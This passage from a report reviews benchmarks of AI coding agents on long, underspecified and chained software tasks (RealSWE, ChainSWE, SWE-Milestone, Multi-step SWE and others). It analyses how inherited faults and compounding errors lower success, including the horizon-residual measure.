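| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

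The drops are much larger than in RealSWE, but the researchers chose the tasks to produce them. Three of the models score 100% at the start because the researchers kept only tasks that those three could solve. They also selected the shortened tasks so that half were ones the agent had always failed without the missing detail. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often vague requests fail in practice. It's more useful for showing how much of the drop agents can recover by asking, and none recovered all of it.

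When models could ask questions, four of the five did better with two details missing than with one. The two groups contained different tasks, so this may mean little, but models could also notice a larger omission more easily. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that agents often confidently assumed the wrong file when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, but sometimes asked when the detail was deleted.

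Asking too many questions is also a problem, because each one interrupts somebody and may stop the work until the answer arrives. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and the Gemini models too few. SWE-bench scores can't measure either tendency because the agent has nobody to ask during the test.

### The wording of the issue or the size of the change?

Vagueness matters less if a task's difficulty comes mainly from the code. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 repair tasks that one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted several times each. They measured 54 features of the tasks and trained a program to predict from them whether at least one attempt would succeed.

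Some features described the human fix, such as how many lines it deleted and how many separate places it changed. Others described the repository, such as its size and folder structure. The rest described the language of the request, including its length, its pronouns and how deeply its clauses were nested. The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means they perfectly separated solved from unsolved tasks.

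| Features used | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Human fix only | 0.846 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Language of the request only | 0.599 |
| Human fix and repository | 0.861 |
| All features | 0.863 |

The required code change predicted success far better than the wording of the task did. Agents did worst when the fix deleted many lines or involved many separate edits, particularly if the edits were far apart. Adding information about the wording barely improved predictions that already used information about the fix and the repository. The wording mattered somewhat more for tasks of medium difficulty. A feature of the wording was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest.

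The score for the repository alone may be too high. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the tasks at random, so tasks from the same repository could appear in both the training and test data. The program could have learned which repositories were difficult instead of what makes a repository difficult. This matters less for the features of the human fix, which differ from task to task within a repository.

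This result doesn't contradict RealSWE. Al-Haque and Johnson compared thousands of different tasks, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the task the same and removed information. Across different tasks, a scattered change to a large codebase is hard however well someone describes it. Al-Haque and Johnson's language features also measure how complicated the sentences are, not whether information is missing. "Can we get them from Google?" is a simple sentence, and they acknowledge that simple sentences can still be ambiguous. An earlier study of seven repair systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that issue quality significantly affected success.

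Someone choosing an agent for long tasks should probably worry first about the size of the changes. But size, like the other features of a fix, is measured from a finished human solution, so it can't be used to estimate the difficulty of a job nobody has done yet.

### METR's messiness factors

Missing details are only part of what makes real work messy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists 16 features that METR expected to be more common in real work than in test tasks and to make work harder for AI agents. The features fall roughly into five areas, though METR doesn't group them itself.

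| Area | Factors |
|---|---|
| The request | Scoring not fully explained; unstated requirements for a useful result; information the agent must seek out |
| Checking the work | No means of checking provided; scoring not fully automatic; hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| Outside events | Environment changes by itself; real-time coordination; opponents who exploit weaknesses |
| Limits and mistakes | A resource that can run out; difficult to start again; early mistakes likely to be permanent |
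| Nature of the task | Comes from real life; unusual situation; agent must modify its own code or tools; agent must improve its general abilities |

A changing goal isn't on the list. The nearest factor is an environment that changes by itself.

Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in about a hundred software and research tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

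Messier tasks also tend to take people longer. To separate the two effects, METR predicted the models' success rate on each task from the human working time, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not.

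The estimated effect of messiness is large, but it can't be extended to very messy work. Going from the average messiness score to 12 would subtract about 71 percentage points from the success rate, yet o3, the best model in the study, succeeded on only 65% of the main set of tasks. METR also warns that it chose factors it expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect.

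The adjustment for length may be imperfect too. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later set of 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steeply. Predictions based on a steady rise will be wrong at some lengths, and because messy tasks tend to be long, part of this error could look like an effect of messiness.

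METR found no sign that progress was slower on messy tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier group. The speed of progress matters a lot to forecasts. In METR's example, which starts from the o1 model, agents would reach month-long tasks about seven months later if the starting task length were halved, and almost five years later if the speed of progress were halved. However, even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with a research project, and the data end with o3, which later models have far surpassed.

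### Working without quick feedback

METR's staff and contractors also read records of the agents' attempts and found that agents often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved working out a hidden mathematical function when each attempt to gather information carried a penalty. In 16 of 32 failed runs, o1 gave up early, sometimes submitting an answer without checking it.

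Quick feedback can hide this weakness. In one task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and knew that its documentation was in a local file. Even the successful agents usually guessed the commands and opened the documentation only after an error. Guessing does little harm when the error appears immediately, but in the Google Books import, a wrong guess about editions would produce no error.

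Tasks that seem messier to people aren't always harder for agents. METR changed a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents by scrambling the file names and no longer telling the agent which report to check. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer instruction led it to search more widely. METR ran only about a hundred attempts across the two versions, so the improvement could be due to chance, but the failed searches show that a specific instruction can mislead an agent.

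### Is vagueness the user's problem?

If one sentence about the desired behaviour raises an agent's score by 8 points, a company might gain more from teaching its staff to write that sentence than from switching models. One can therefore argue that SWE-bench is right to use clear issues, because scores on vague ones also depend on how well the request was written. Simulated users add to the problem, because an agent's score then depends partly on how helpful another model's answers are.

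This is a good argument when the user knows the missing detail and could easily have included it. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Without the age range, it becomes a clear request for all users, and no agent could be expected to notice the omission, so they removed such cases from their benchmark. A team that always writes complete requests also has more reason to trust a SWE-bench score than one that doesn't.

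But users often can't write a complete request. SWE-bench Pro could list every requirement of the Google Books import because someone had already built it and written the tests. The manager has no finished feature to copy from, and part of the job she wants done is working out what should happen when Google returns several matches.

How complete a request is also depends on who reads it. METR tested its agents on some of its own internal issues, one of which was to write simple comments in ten files. Maintainers of the code took less than five minutes, an outside contractor took about an hour and a half, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. METR thinks the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. To make such a request clear to an outsider, the maintainers would have to write down much of what they know, which could take them longer than adding the comments.

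Handling vague requests is also partly a skill of the agent, because models differ even when the user is the same. GPT-4o once took a question about the tallest building in the world in 1972 to mean the tallest completed that year, while o1-preview understood it correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed most of the gaps in the shortened issues when encouraged to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder noticed none.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of vagueness and scarce feedback by giving agents the same task in full, in a shortened form, and in a shortened form with questions allowed, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. The drop in performance from the full version to the shortened one shows how much the missing information matters to that agent, and the recovery when questions are allowed shows how well the agent can get it back. Neither number measures the effect of late feedback. Even if the manager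 specified that the import must always pick the right edition, the agent would still have no quick way to find out whether it had.

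## What happens when each change builds on the agent's earlier work?

Suppose the Google Books import picks the wrong edition for some books and nobody notices. The manager then asks for a list of new releases, and the agent builds it from the publication dates the import saved. The list will show old books as new even if the agent's code for the list is correct. This can't happen in SWE-bench, where agents never build on their own earlier fixes.

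An agent may have a low success rate on a long job because its earlier work left faults in the code, or because the later parts of the job are harder. To separate these causes, researchers can compare how the agent does on the same task when it starts from its own earlier code and when it starts from a reference state, a version of the repository with verified changes in place of the agent's own. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison.

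### The same bugs on clean and inherited code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. The bugs come from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. Each chain has three to five bugs from one project, in the order people fixed them, and the human fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change.

In the reference mode, the researchers reset the project before each bug and applied the human fixes for all the earlier ones. In the sequential mode, they kept the agent's own patches from earlier bugs, right or wrong. Both modes used the same model, harness and issue text, and the agent started a fresh conversation for each bug, so the code was almost the only difference. The reference mode also included the developers' tests for the earlier bugs. Jin and colleagues don't mention adding these tests in the sequential mode, so agents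 may have had slightly more to learn from in the reference mode.

Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the reference state and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes, averaged over seven models and three methods of managing the conversation. Every model did worse when it built on its own changes, with all three methods.

| GPT-5.5 started from | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed |
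|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

Both modes start the first bug from the same code, and their scores on it are almost equal, as expected. From the reference state, GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs, perhaps because the earlier human fixes showed how that part of the code worked. So the difficulty of the later bugs can't explain the fall to 28.2%.

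Jin and colleagues also let the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next, so that it could see what it had done and why. This didn't usually help the agent work around its earlier faulty patches, and the average rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 gained about five points, but the other six models gained little or nothing.

### How an early change breaks a later fix

One chain consists of three bugs in DSPy, a library for building programs around language models. The human fix for the second bug didn't change the file `functional.py`, but GPT-5.5's fix did, adding a step that converted raw bytes to text. The third bug required a change to the same file. GPT-5.5 could fix the third bug when it started from the reference state, but failed when it started from its own earlier edit, because four previously passing tests failed.

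Early patches more often changed too little than too much. Where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single shared file, missing changes outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. In a chain from a library that turns Python classes into data schemas, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to the second bug only with a script that reproduced the problem, and never edited the faulty file. It then failed to fix the third bug, which it could fix when starting from the reference state, and several tests that should have kept passing failed.

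The way ChainSWE grades later bugs probably contributes to failures like this one. The pass-to-pass tests for the third bug come from a codebase in which people had already fixed the second, so they can include tests of that earlier fix. An agent that didn't fix the second bug may then fail the third even if its fix for that bug is correct, so one mistake counts as two failures. This scoring is defensible because a project with an unfixed bug is still broken, but it means the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% doesn't only measure how much harder the later bugs became.

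The results for whole chains also suggest that agents do worse on inherited code mainly because of their earlier mistakes, and that they lose little by building on correct fixes. On average, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they worked from the reference state and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. In the sequential mode, GPT-5.5 fixed 28.2% of the third bugs and completed about 23% of the chains, so when it fixed the third bug, it had usually fixed the first two as well.

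Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the reference state. They attribute these 318 failures to the agent's earlier changes. Some may be due to chance, because an agent that fixes a bug on one attempt can fail on the next even when nothing has changed.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. An appendix breaks the results down by each chain's source benchmark, and the gaps between the reference and sequential modes range from 2.0 to 10.8 points. These can't average out to the 22.4 points in the main results. Weighted by the number of chains, they average about 7.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A few figures for Claude models, such as 38.0%, also don't match any whole number of bugs out of 304, although averaging over several runs could produce them.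 Inherited changes lowered scores in every breakdown, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size remains uncertain.

### Larger steps and a continuous session

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind SWE-bench Pro) makes a similar comparison with much larger pieces of work. It uses AI agents to sort the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that serve one purpose. An average milestone changes 27 files, and its human solution has about 570 lines. One milestone requires the agent to move go-zero, a framework for web services, to a new version of its database library, which involves rewriting the code that times each database command and records errors.

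Some milestones depend on others, so an agent receives a milestone only after submitting the work it builds on. The agent works through the whole project in one continuous session, and the researchers test a copy of the code saved after each submission. For comparison, they give agents each milestone separately, starting from the correct version of the code.

Agents scored over 80% when they did the milestones separately. When they worked continuously and built on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

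The milestone, its specification and its tests are the same in both settings, but in continuous work the agent has its own earlier code and a long conversation, which the harness has to shorten from time to time. Peng and colleagues point out that repairing the code and clearing the conversation are separate interventions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to inherited code. ChainSWE separated the two effects and found that the conversation made little difference on average, but its chains were far shorter.

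The high scores on separate milestones are also partly due to how the researchers built the benchmark. They had a strong agent try each milestone, looked at the tests it failed, and added missing information to the specification. After several rounds, leading models typically scored between 80% and 90%. This revision was sensible, because a milestone that no agent can complete in isolation can't be used to measure the effect of earlier work. But the resulting scores don't estimate how often agents complete milestones of this size in everyday projects, where specifications aren't revised this way.

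### What the 38% measures

These percentages are based on a score that combines recall and precision, so they are not solve rates. For each milestone, Deng, Chen and colleagues calculate recall as the share of newly required tests that the agent made pass. They calculate precision as the number of tests fixed divided by the number fixed plus the number of previously passing tests broken, with one added to the top and bottom so that the formula works when both numbers are zero. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, a kind of average that stays low if either is low.

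An average milestone has about 17 tests for the new work and 6,218 for everything that should keep working. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 of the old ones, fewer than 2% of them. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 18 divided by 118, or about 15%, and its score is 26%. A single fault in a widely used part of the code can break that many tests, so an agent can score low even when most of the software still works.

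The stricter measure is the share of milestones on which every test passed. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, 13.37%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 8.46% in the run with the highest score. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early in a project or depended on few others.

As the work went on, agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but failed to keep old ones working. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had an average recall of 56% and an average precision of 38%. Tracking individual tests from one milestone to the next showed that more and more of the later failures were carried over from earlier ones. As in ChainSWE, a fault that stays in the code can count against the agent repeatedly.

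The one advantage of continuous work came around the middle of a project, when agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than for the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code. This advantage disappeared towards the end as they spent more time dealing with accumulated faults.

The two studies disagree about which early mistakes are most common. Jin and colleagues mostly found missing changes, while Deng, Chen and colleagues attribute 57% of the events in their chains of errors to faulty logic in code the agent had written in the right place. Their methods differ enough to explain this. Jin and colleagues compared the files an agent changed with those in the human fix, so a wrong calculation in the right file wouldn't show up as a missing change. Deng, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code and classify the mistakes, and did this for only one model's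 work.

Neither study gave the agent the hidden test results before it moved on. In a real project, a reviewer would probably have sent back DeepSeek's script, and the agent would have started the third bug with better code. The reference state represents a project where someone corrects every mistake between tasks, while the sequential mode represents one where nobody corrects any. Most teams are between the two, so the more carefully a team reviews each change, the closer its results should be to those from the reference state.

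Researchers sometimes remove inherited mistakes on purpose. *EvoArena* (2026) includes SWE-Chain-Evo, a set of 50 chains of tasks from 12 projects. After every step, the researchers apply the reference change, whatever the agent submitted. This lets them study how agents cope with a changing codebase separately from the agents' earlier errors. Although the tasks form a long sequence, a team can learn little from the score about how an agent would do working alone for a day.

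### Long jobs with one final grade

Some benchmarks use one much larger task instead of a series of linked tasks. SWE-EVO (Thai et al., 2025) requires an agent to make all the changes between one release of a program and the next as a single task. The same model in the same harness solved about 65% of isolated issues but only 21% of these larger tasks.

The large drop doesn't isolate the effect of inherited code, because a release contains far more work than a single issue and there is no reference state for its later parts. SWE-EVO also resets the code before every task, so an agent builds on its own work only within a release.

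In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 20 jobs that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, in a different programming language and pass about 3,600 tests. Another is to build a copy of the workplace chat service Slack. An AI agent clicks through the finished product to check the interface, and the job fails if either the interface or the underlying program isn't good enough.

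The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each job, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The agents had between two and ten hours for each job. An expert would need much longer, but the agents also work much faster.

An agent that builds a chat service depends on its own earlier decisions. If it chooses a poor way to store messages in the first hour, it may have to work around that choice for the rest of the run. But SWE-Marathon grades each job only once, at the end, so its success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of an early mistake like this or because it couldn't build one of the later features.

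Partial credit shows more clearly how far an agent got. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) has 46 tasks, including repairing a robot's mapping software and reproducing scientific results. The agent has 90 minutes for each task and earns points separately for its several parts. Grok 4.5 did best, earning at least 95% of the points on 28.3% of the tasks and about half the points on average. Across all 17 models, 62.8% of runs made some real progress but fell short of the 95% mark. A pass-or-fail grader would have scored them the same as runs that achieved nothing.

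### Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) combines very large tasks with separate grading of every step. The benchmark has 69 tasks of five to 15 steps each, for a total of 574 steps, and the agent has two to four hours per step. Each new step continues from the code the agent left after the previous one.

In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Lua language. The first step requires support for Lua 5.1, and later steps extend the interpreter to support versions up to 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations. An agent that treated all numbers the same way in the first step was right to do so for Lua 5.1, but it later has to change this without breaking the rest of the interpreter.

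The researchers ran nine models four times on every task. A run solves a task only if it passes every step.

| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved, all attempts | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
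| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

No model solved 38 of the 69 tasks. With so few tasks, the solve rates are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%. Even so, the strongest models available passed around half of the steps and rarely completed a whole task. (Part of that difference comes simply from the number of steps.)

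Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Building on faulty code may account for some of this gap, but the figures also mix easy tasks with hard ones and strong models with weak ones. An agent that could do every step of half the tasks and no step of the others would show an even larger gap without any fault carrying over. Most of the graders also retest earlier features, so an agent may have to repair the previous step before it can pass the current one. Zeng and colleagues list testing each step from a reference state as future work. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from inherited code.

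Averaged over all models, agents solved 15.0% of the tasks that involved speeding up parts of an existing library, but only 2.9% of those that involved upgrading a system, such as the Lua interpreter, through successive versions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the first kind and 1.3% of the second. This may be because agents upgrading a system often have to change behaviour that they built earlier. In the library tasks, the output has to stay the same and each step mostly concerns a new part of the code.

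This pattern is consistent with agents finding it especially hard to revise their own work, but the tasks differ in other ways. Agents start the speed tasks with working code, but for the upgrade tasks they get a specification and must write the entire first version. For the programming language PHP, the reference solution to that first step alone has about 37,000 lines.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

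An agent can pass every test and still leave code that makes the next change harder. If it copies a date calculation into five places, the program works, but anyone who later changes the calculation has to find all five. METR's maintainers rejected some patches because they were wordy, and that kind of untidiness can build up over a long series of changes.

SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al., 2026) directly measures what happens when agents build on their own earlier code. According to Zeng and colleagues, it has 36 Python problems with 196 checkpoints, and the agent starts each program from scratch and extends it at each checkpoint. Besides running tests, the researchers track structural erosion (the code becoming less well organised) and verbosity (the code becoming longer than it needs to be). Both are indirect measures of how easy the code is to work with. A longer program isn't always worse,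 and erosion and verbosity matter in practice only if they make later changes slower or more likely to fail.

SWE-Chain (Lam et al., 2026) follows 155 successive upgrades of Python packages. It records a regression when a test that passed before an upgrade fails after it. This links the damage to the upgrade that caused it, whereas in ChainSWE a fault can also count against the agent on later bugs.

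### Why the scores can't be ranked

The benchmarks differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| Benchmark | Task size | What persists | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE | 3–5 bugs per chain | The agent's code from one bug to the next | All tests for a bug pass | Best: 49.0% of bugs; 25.0% of whole chains |
| SWE-Milestone | 9–23 milestones per project, about 570 lines each | Code and conversation across milestones | Partial credit for tests fixed, less for tests broken | Best: 38.03%; 13.37% of milestones completed |
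| SWE-EVO | One software release, about 611 lines | Nothing between tasks | Release completed | 21%, for the model compared above |
| SWE-Marathon | One job of 40–400 expert hours | Everything within one run | All final checks pass | No combination above 30% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | One job with a 90-minute limit | Everything within one run | At least 95% of points | Best: 28.3% |
| Multi-step SWE | 5–15 steps of 2–4 hours | The agent's code from one step to the next | Every step passes | Best: 18.5% |

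The results in the last column depend on each benchmark's scoring rule, so they don't show that Multi-step SWE is harder than Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. If Li and colleagues had required full marks instead of 95%, Grok 4.5 would have scored 19.6% on the same runs. Zeng and colleagues could have reported 31.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 by counting every task it solved at least once. In SWE-Milestone, the choice of rule even changes which model comes first.

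A low score on a benchmark partly reflects how difficult its builders chose to make it. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half the bugs from the reference state. Deng, Chen and colleagues revised their specifications until strong models could complete most of the milestones separately. Li and colleagues adjusted their tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

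The studies also tested different generations of models. The best result in SWE-Milestone comes from Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models in ChainSWE include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Multi-step SWE tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are considerably stronger, so its 18.5% can't mean that agents have become worse at long work since the 38.03% in SWE-Milestone. Current models do still fail at most long sequences of large changes. It is unknown whether their performance drops less than their predecessors' when they build on their own code, because the two studies with a reference state didn't include them.

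## Do long tasks fail only because small errors add up?

Claude Opus 5.5 passed more than half of the steps in Multi-step SWE but solved fewer than one task in five. This can happen even if an agent doesn't get worse as it works, because each step is another chance to fail. If that is the whole explanation, we can predict success on a long task from success on its individual steps. But if the agent's earlier work also makes later steps harder, testing the steps separately will overestimate how often it completes the whole task.

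Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success falls as tasks get longer. A longer task may have more stages that must all succeed, even if no stage is harder than those in a shorter task. The stages may also be harder, for example because long tasks contain more results that are difficult to check. Finally, the agent's earlier work may cause later failures, either through faults it left in the code or through a long record of commands and output that distracts it.

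Each explanation needs its own test. Researchers can measure the effect of having more stages by testing every stage separately and combining the results. To rule out harder stages as the cause, they have to compare short and long jobs whose stages are equally difficult. To measure the effect of earlier work, they can repair or clear it and see whether the success rate recovers.

### Multiplying the stages

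Suppose the Google Books import has two stages, fetching the data and saving it to the right pages. An agent completes the first stage in 90% of attempts. When it starts from code with a correct first stage, it completes the second in 80%. The predicted success rate for the whole job is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

More generally, let q₁ be the chance of passing the first stage, q₂ the chance of passing the second when the first is correct, and so on. The predicted success rate for a job with n stages is

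P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even when later stages depend on earlier ones. The product is correct only if the agent meets the same conditions in the separate tests as in the full job. Peng and colleagues measure each q from a prepared checkpoint, a saved state with specified code, history and instructions. The full job may differ from those checkpoints, so the product is a prediction and may be wrong.

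If every step has the same success rate p, the predicted chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to calculate that success drops below a given level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right falls below 50% success at step 69, and one that gets 99.5% right does so at step 139, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can handle.

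A small gain on a short benchmark could therefore mean a large gain on long jobs. For a job of ten independent repairs like those in SWE-bench Verified, the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% would lift the predicted success rate from 5.6% to 12.0%. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that the success rate is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Some of the benchmark's grades are also wrong.

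### The horizon residual

In Peng and colleagues' main example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. Multiplying those rates (0.8⁴) gives about a 41% chance of completing all four, so the agent would fail most of these jobs even if its performance didn't decline as it worked.

Now suppose it completes only 10% of them. Peng and colleagues express the difference between prediction and result as the horizon residual:

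Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Here the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A positive residual means the agent does worse on the whole job than its stage results predict, and a negative one means it does better. If the residual is close to zero, the number of stages and their separate success rates are enough to explain the result.

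The residual can be negative because agents can recover from mistakes. Suppose a final test run exposes half of the failed repairs and the agent then fixes them. Each repair is then correct 90% of the time, so the agent completes about 66% of the jobs instead of 41%, and the residual is −0.47. The simple product leaves out this recovery because it treats every failed stage as the end of the job. Recovery can also hide harm. If an agent's earlier edits cause some new failures but it repairs an equal number of old ones, the residual will be zero.

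When researchers can check each stage during the full job, they can split the residual into one part per stage. In the four-repair example, the parts might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair has the biggest shortfall and is the place to start looking, although the agent may have caused the problem during the first repair, with no visible effect until the third.

The residual also takes many runs to measure. If researchers test each repair 20 times and the full job succeeds in two of 20 runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.8. With 100 full runs, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 2.1. Desai and colleagues report that a single run in SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars, so measuring the residual this precisely is expensive for jobs of that size.

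The residual can also change, and even switch sign, depending on where the job is divided into stages. Dividing the job also helps the agent. An agent told in a separate test to change the storage code doesn't have to work out that it needs changing. A positive residual may therefore mean only that the agent had to make its own plan in the full job. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the sign stays the same.

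### Why published averages don't settle the question

If each bug in a chain of three had the same, independent chance of being fixed, cubing ChainSWE's averages would give the chance of fixing all three. That chance would be about 20% from the reference state, where the average is 58.9%, and about 5% on inherited code, where it is 36.5%. The residual, which is the natural log of the ratio between the two unrounded results, would be 1.44.

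But agents that inherited their own changes completed 17.0% of the chains, not 5%. Repeated failures in one chain lower the average success rate per bug, but they don't further reduce the share of chains completed.

Comparing 17.0% with the 20.0% of chains completed from the reference state gives a residual of only about 0.16. The figure is rough because it pools seven models and three ways of managing the conversation. The reference state also contains human fixes, which may be easier or harder to build on than an agent's own correct fixes. Still, the small residual fits the earlier sign that agents lose little by building on correct fixes. Inherited faults therefore matter a lot if a team wants to fix as many bugs as possible, but much less if it needs the whole chain to work.

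Scores on SWE-Milestone fall from over 80% to 38%, but they include partial credit and so aren't probabilities. This means we can't use them to calculate how much of the fall is left unexplained by small errors adding up.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate success. Tasks in Multi-step SWE average about eight steps, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps. Eight steps at that rate would give a success rate of about 1%, yet the model solved 18.5% of the tasks. This is probably because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, where it passed every step, rather than because it was especially good at recovering from errors. Researchers therefore have to calculate the product for each task before averaging.

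### Putting errors into the history

Sinha and colleagues directly tested the effect of earlier mistakes, using a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, its chance wouldn't have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore means the models made mistakes more often as they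 went on, not just that an early mistake made every later total wrong.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that longer text is harder to handle in itself. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) handled a correct history almost perfectly, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

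The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Their history also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

Today's leading coding agents also reason before they act, so this effect may be small for them. That would fit ChainSWE, where keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made little difference on average. But even if a coding agent ignores the conversation, it still has to deal with its earlier mistakes, because the faulty code is still in the project. Sinha and colleagues also caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world work.

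A stage of a task can count as a success and still make later stages more likely to fail. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports on a robot that completed each stage of a task more than 91% of the time from ideal starting positions. Multiplying the success rates of two such stages predicts that it should grasp an object and then insert it at least 83% of the time, but it did so only 55.5% of the time. When the researchers trained it to finish each stage in a position that suited the next one, the figure rose to 87.3%. Robots differ greatly from software, but this problem resembles code that passes its tests and still makes the next change harder.

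### Making tasks longer on purpose

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead lengthened tasks in controlled ways. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, but not work on software projects. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight actions, even if an agent makes mistakes and takes more.

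The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds necessary stages to an existing task, such as extra permission checks before changing a file. Breadth extension combines several separate tasks into one. For example, a robot might have to stack cubes and then line up spheres without knocking the cubes over.

These extensions roughly match the two measures that separate the hundred renames from the database migration. Peng and colleagues call these measures work exposure, the number of stages that must succeed, and dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent stages. They want benchmarks to report both. Combining separate tasks mainly increases work exposure, whereas inserting stages into one task can increase both. If agents did much worse on deep tasks than on shallow ones with the same number of equally difficult stages, that would be good evidence that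 dependence itself causes failures.

This comparison isn't quite possible with HORIZON, because Wang and colleagues consider breadth extension better suited to websites and robots, and depth extension better suited to operating systems and databases. Any difference in results between the two could therefore come from the kind of work.

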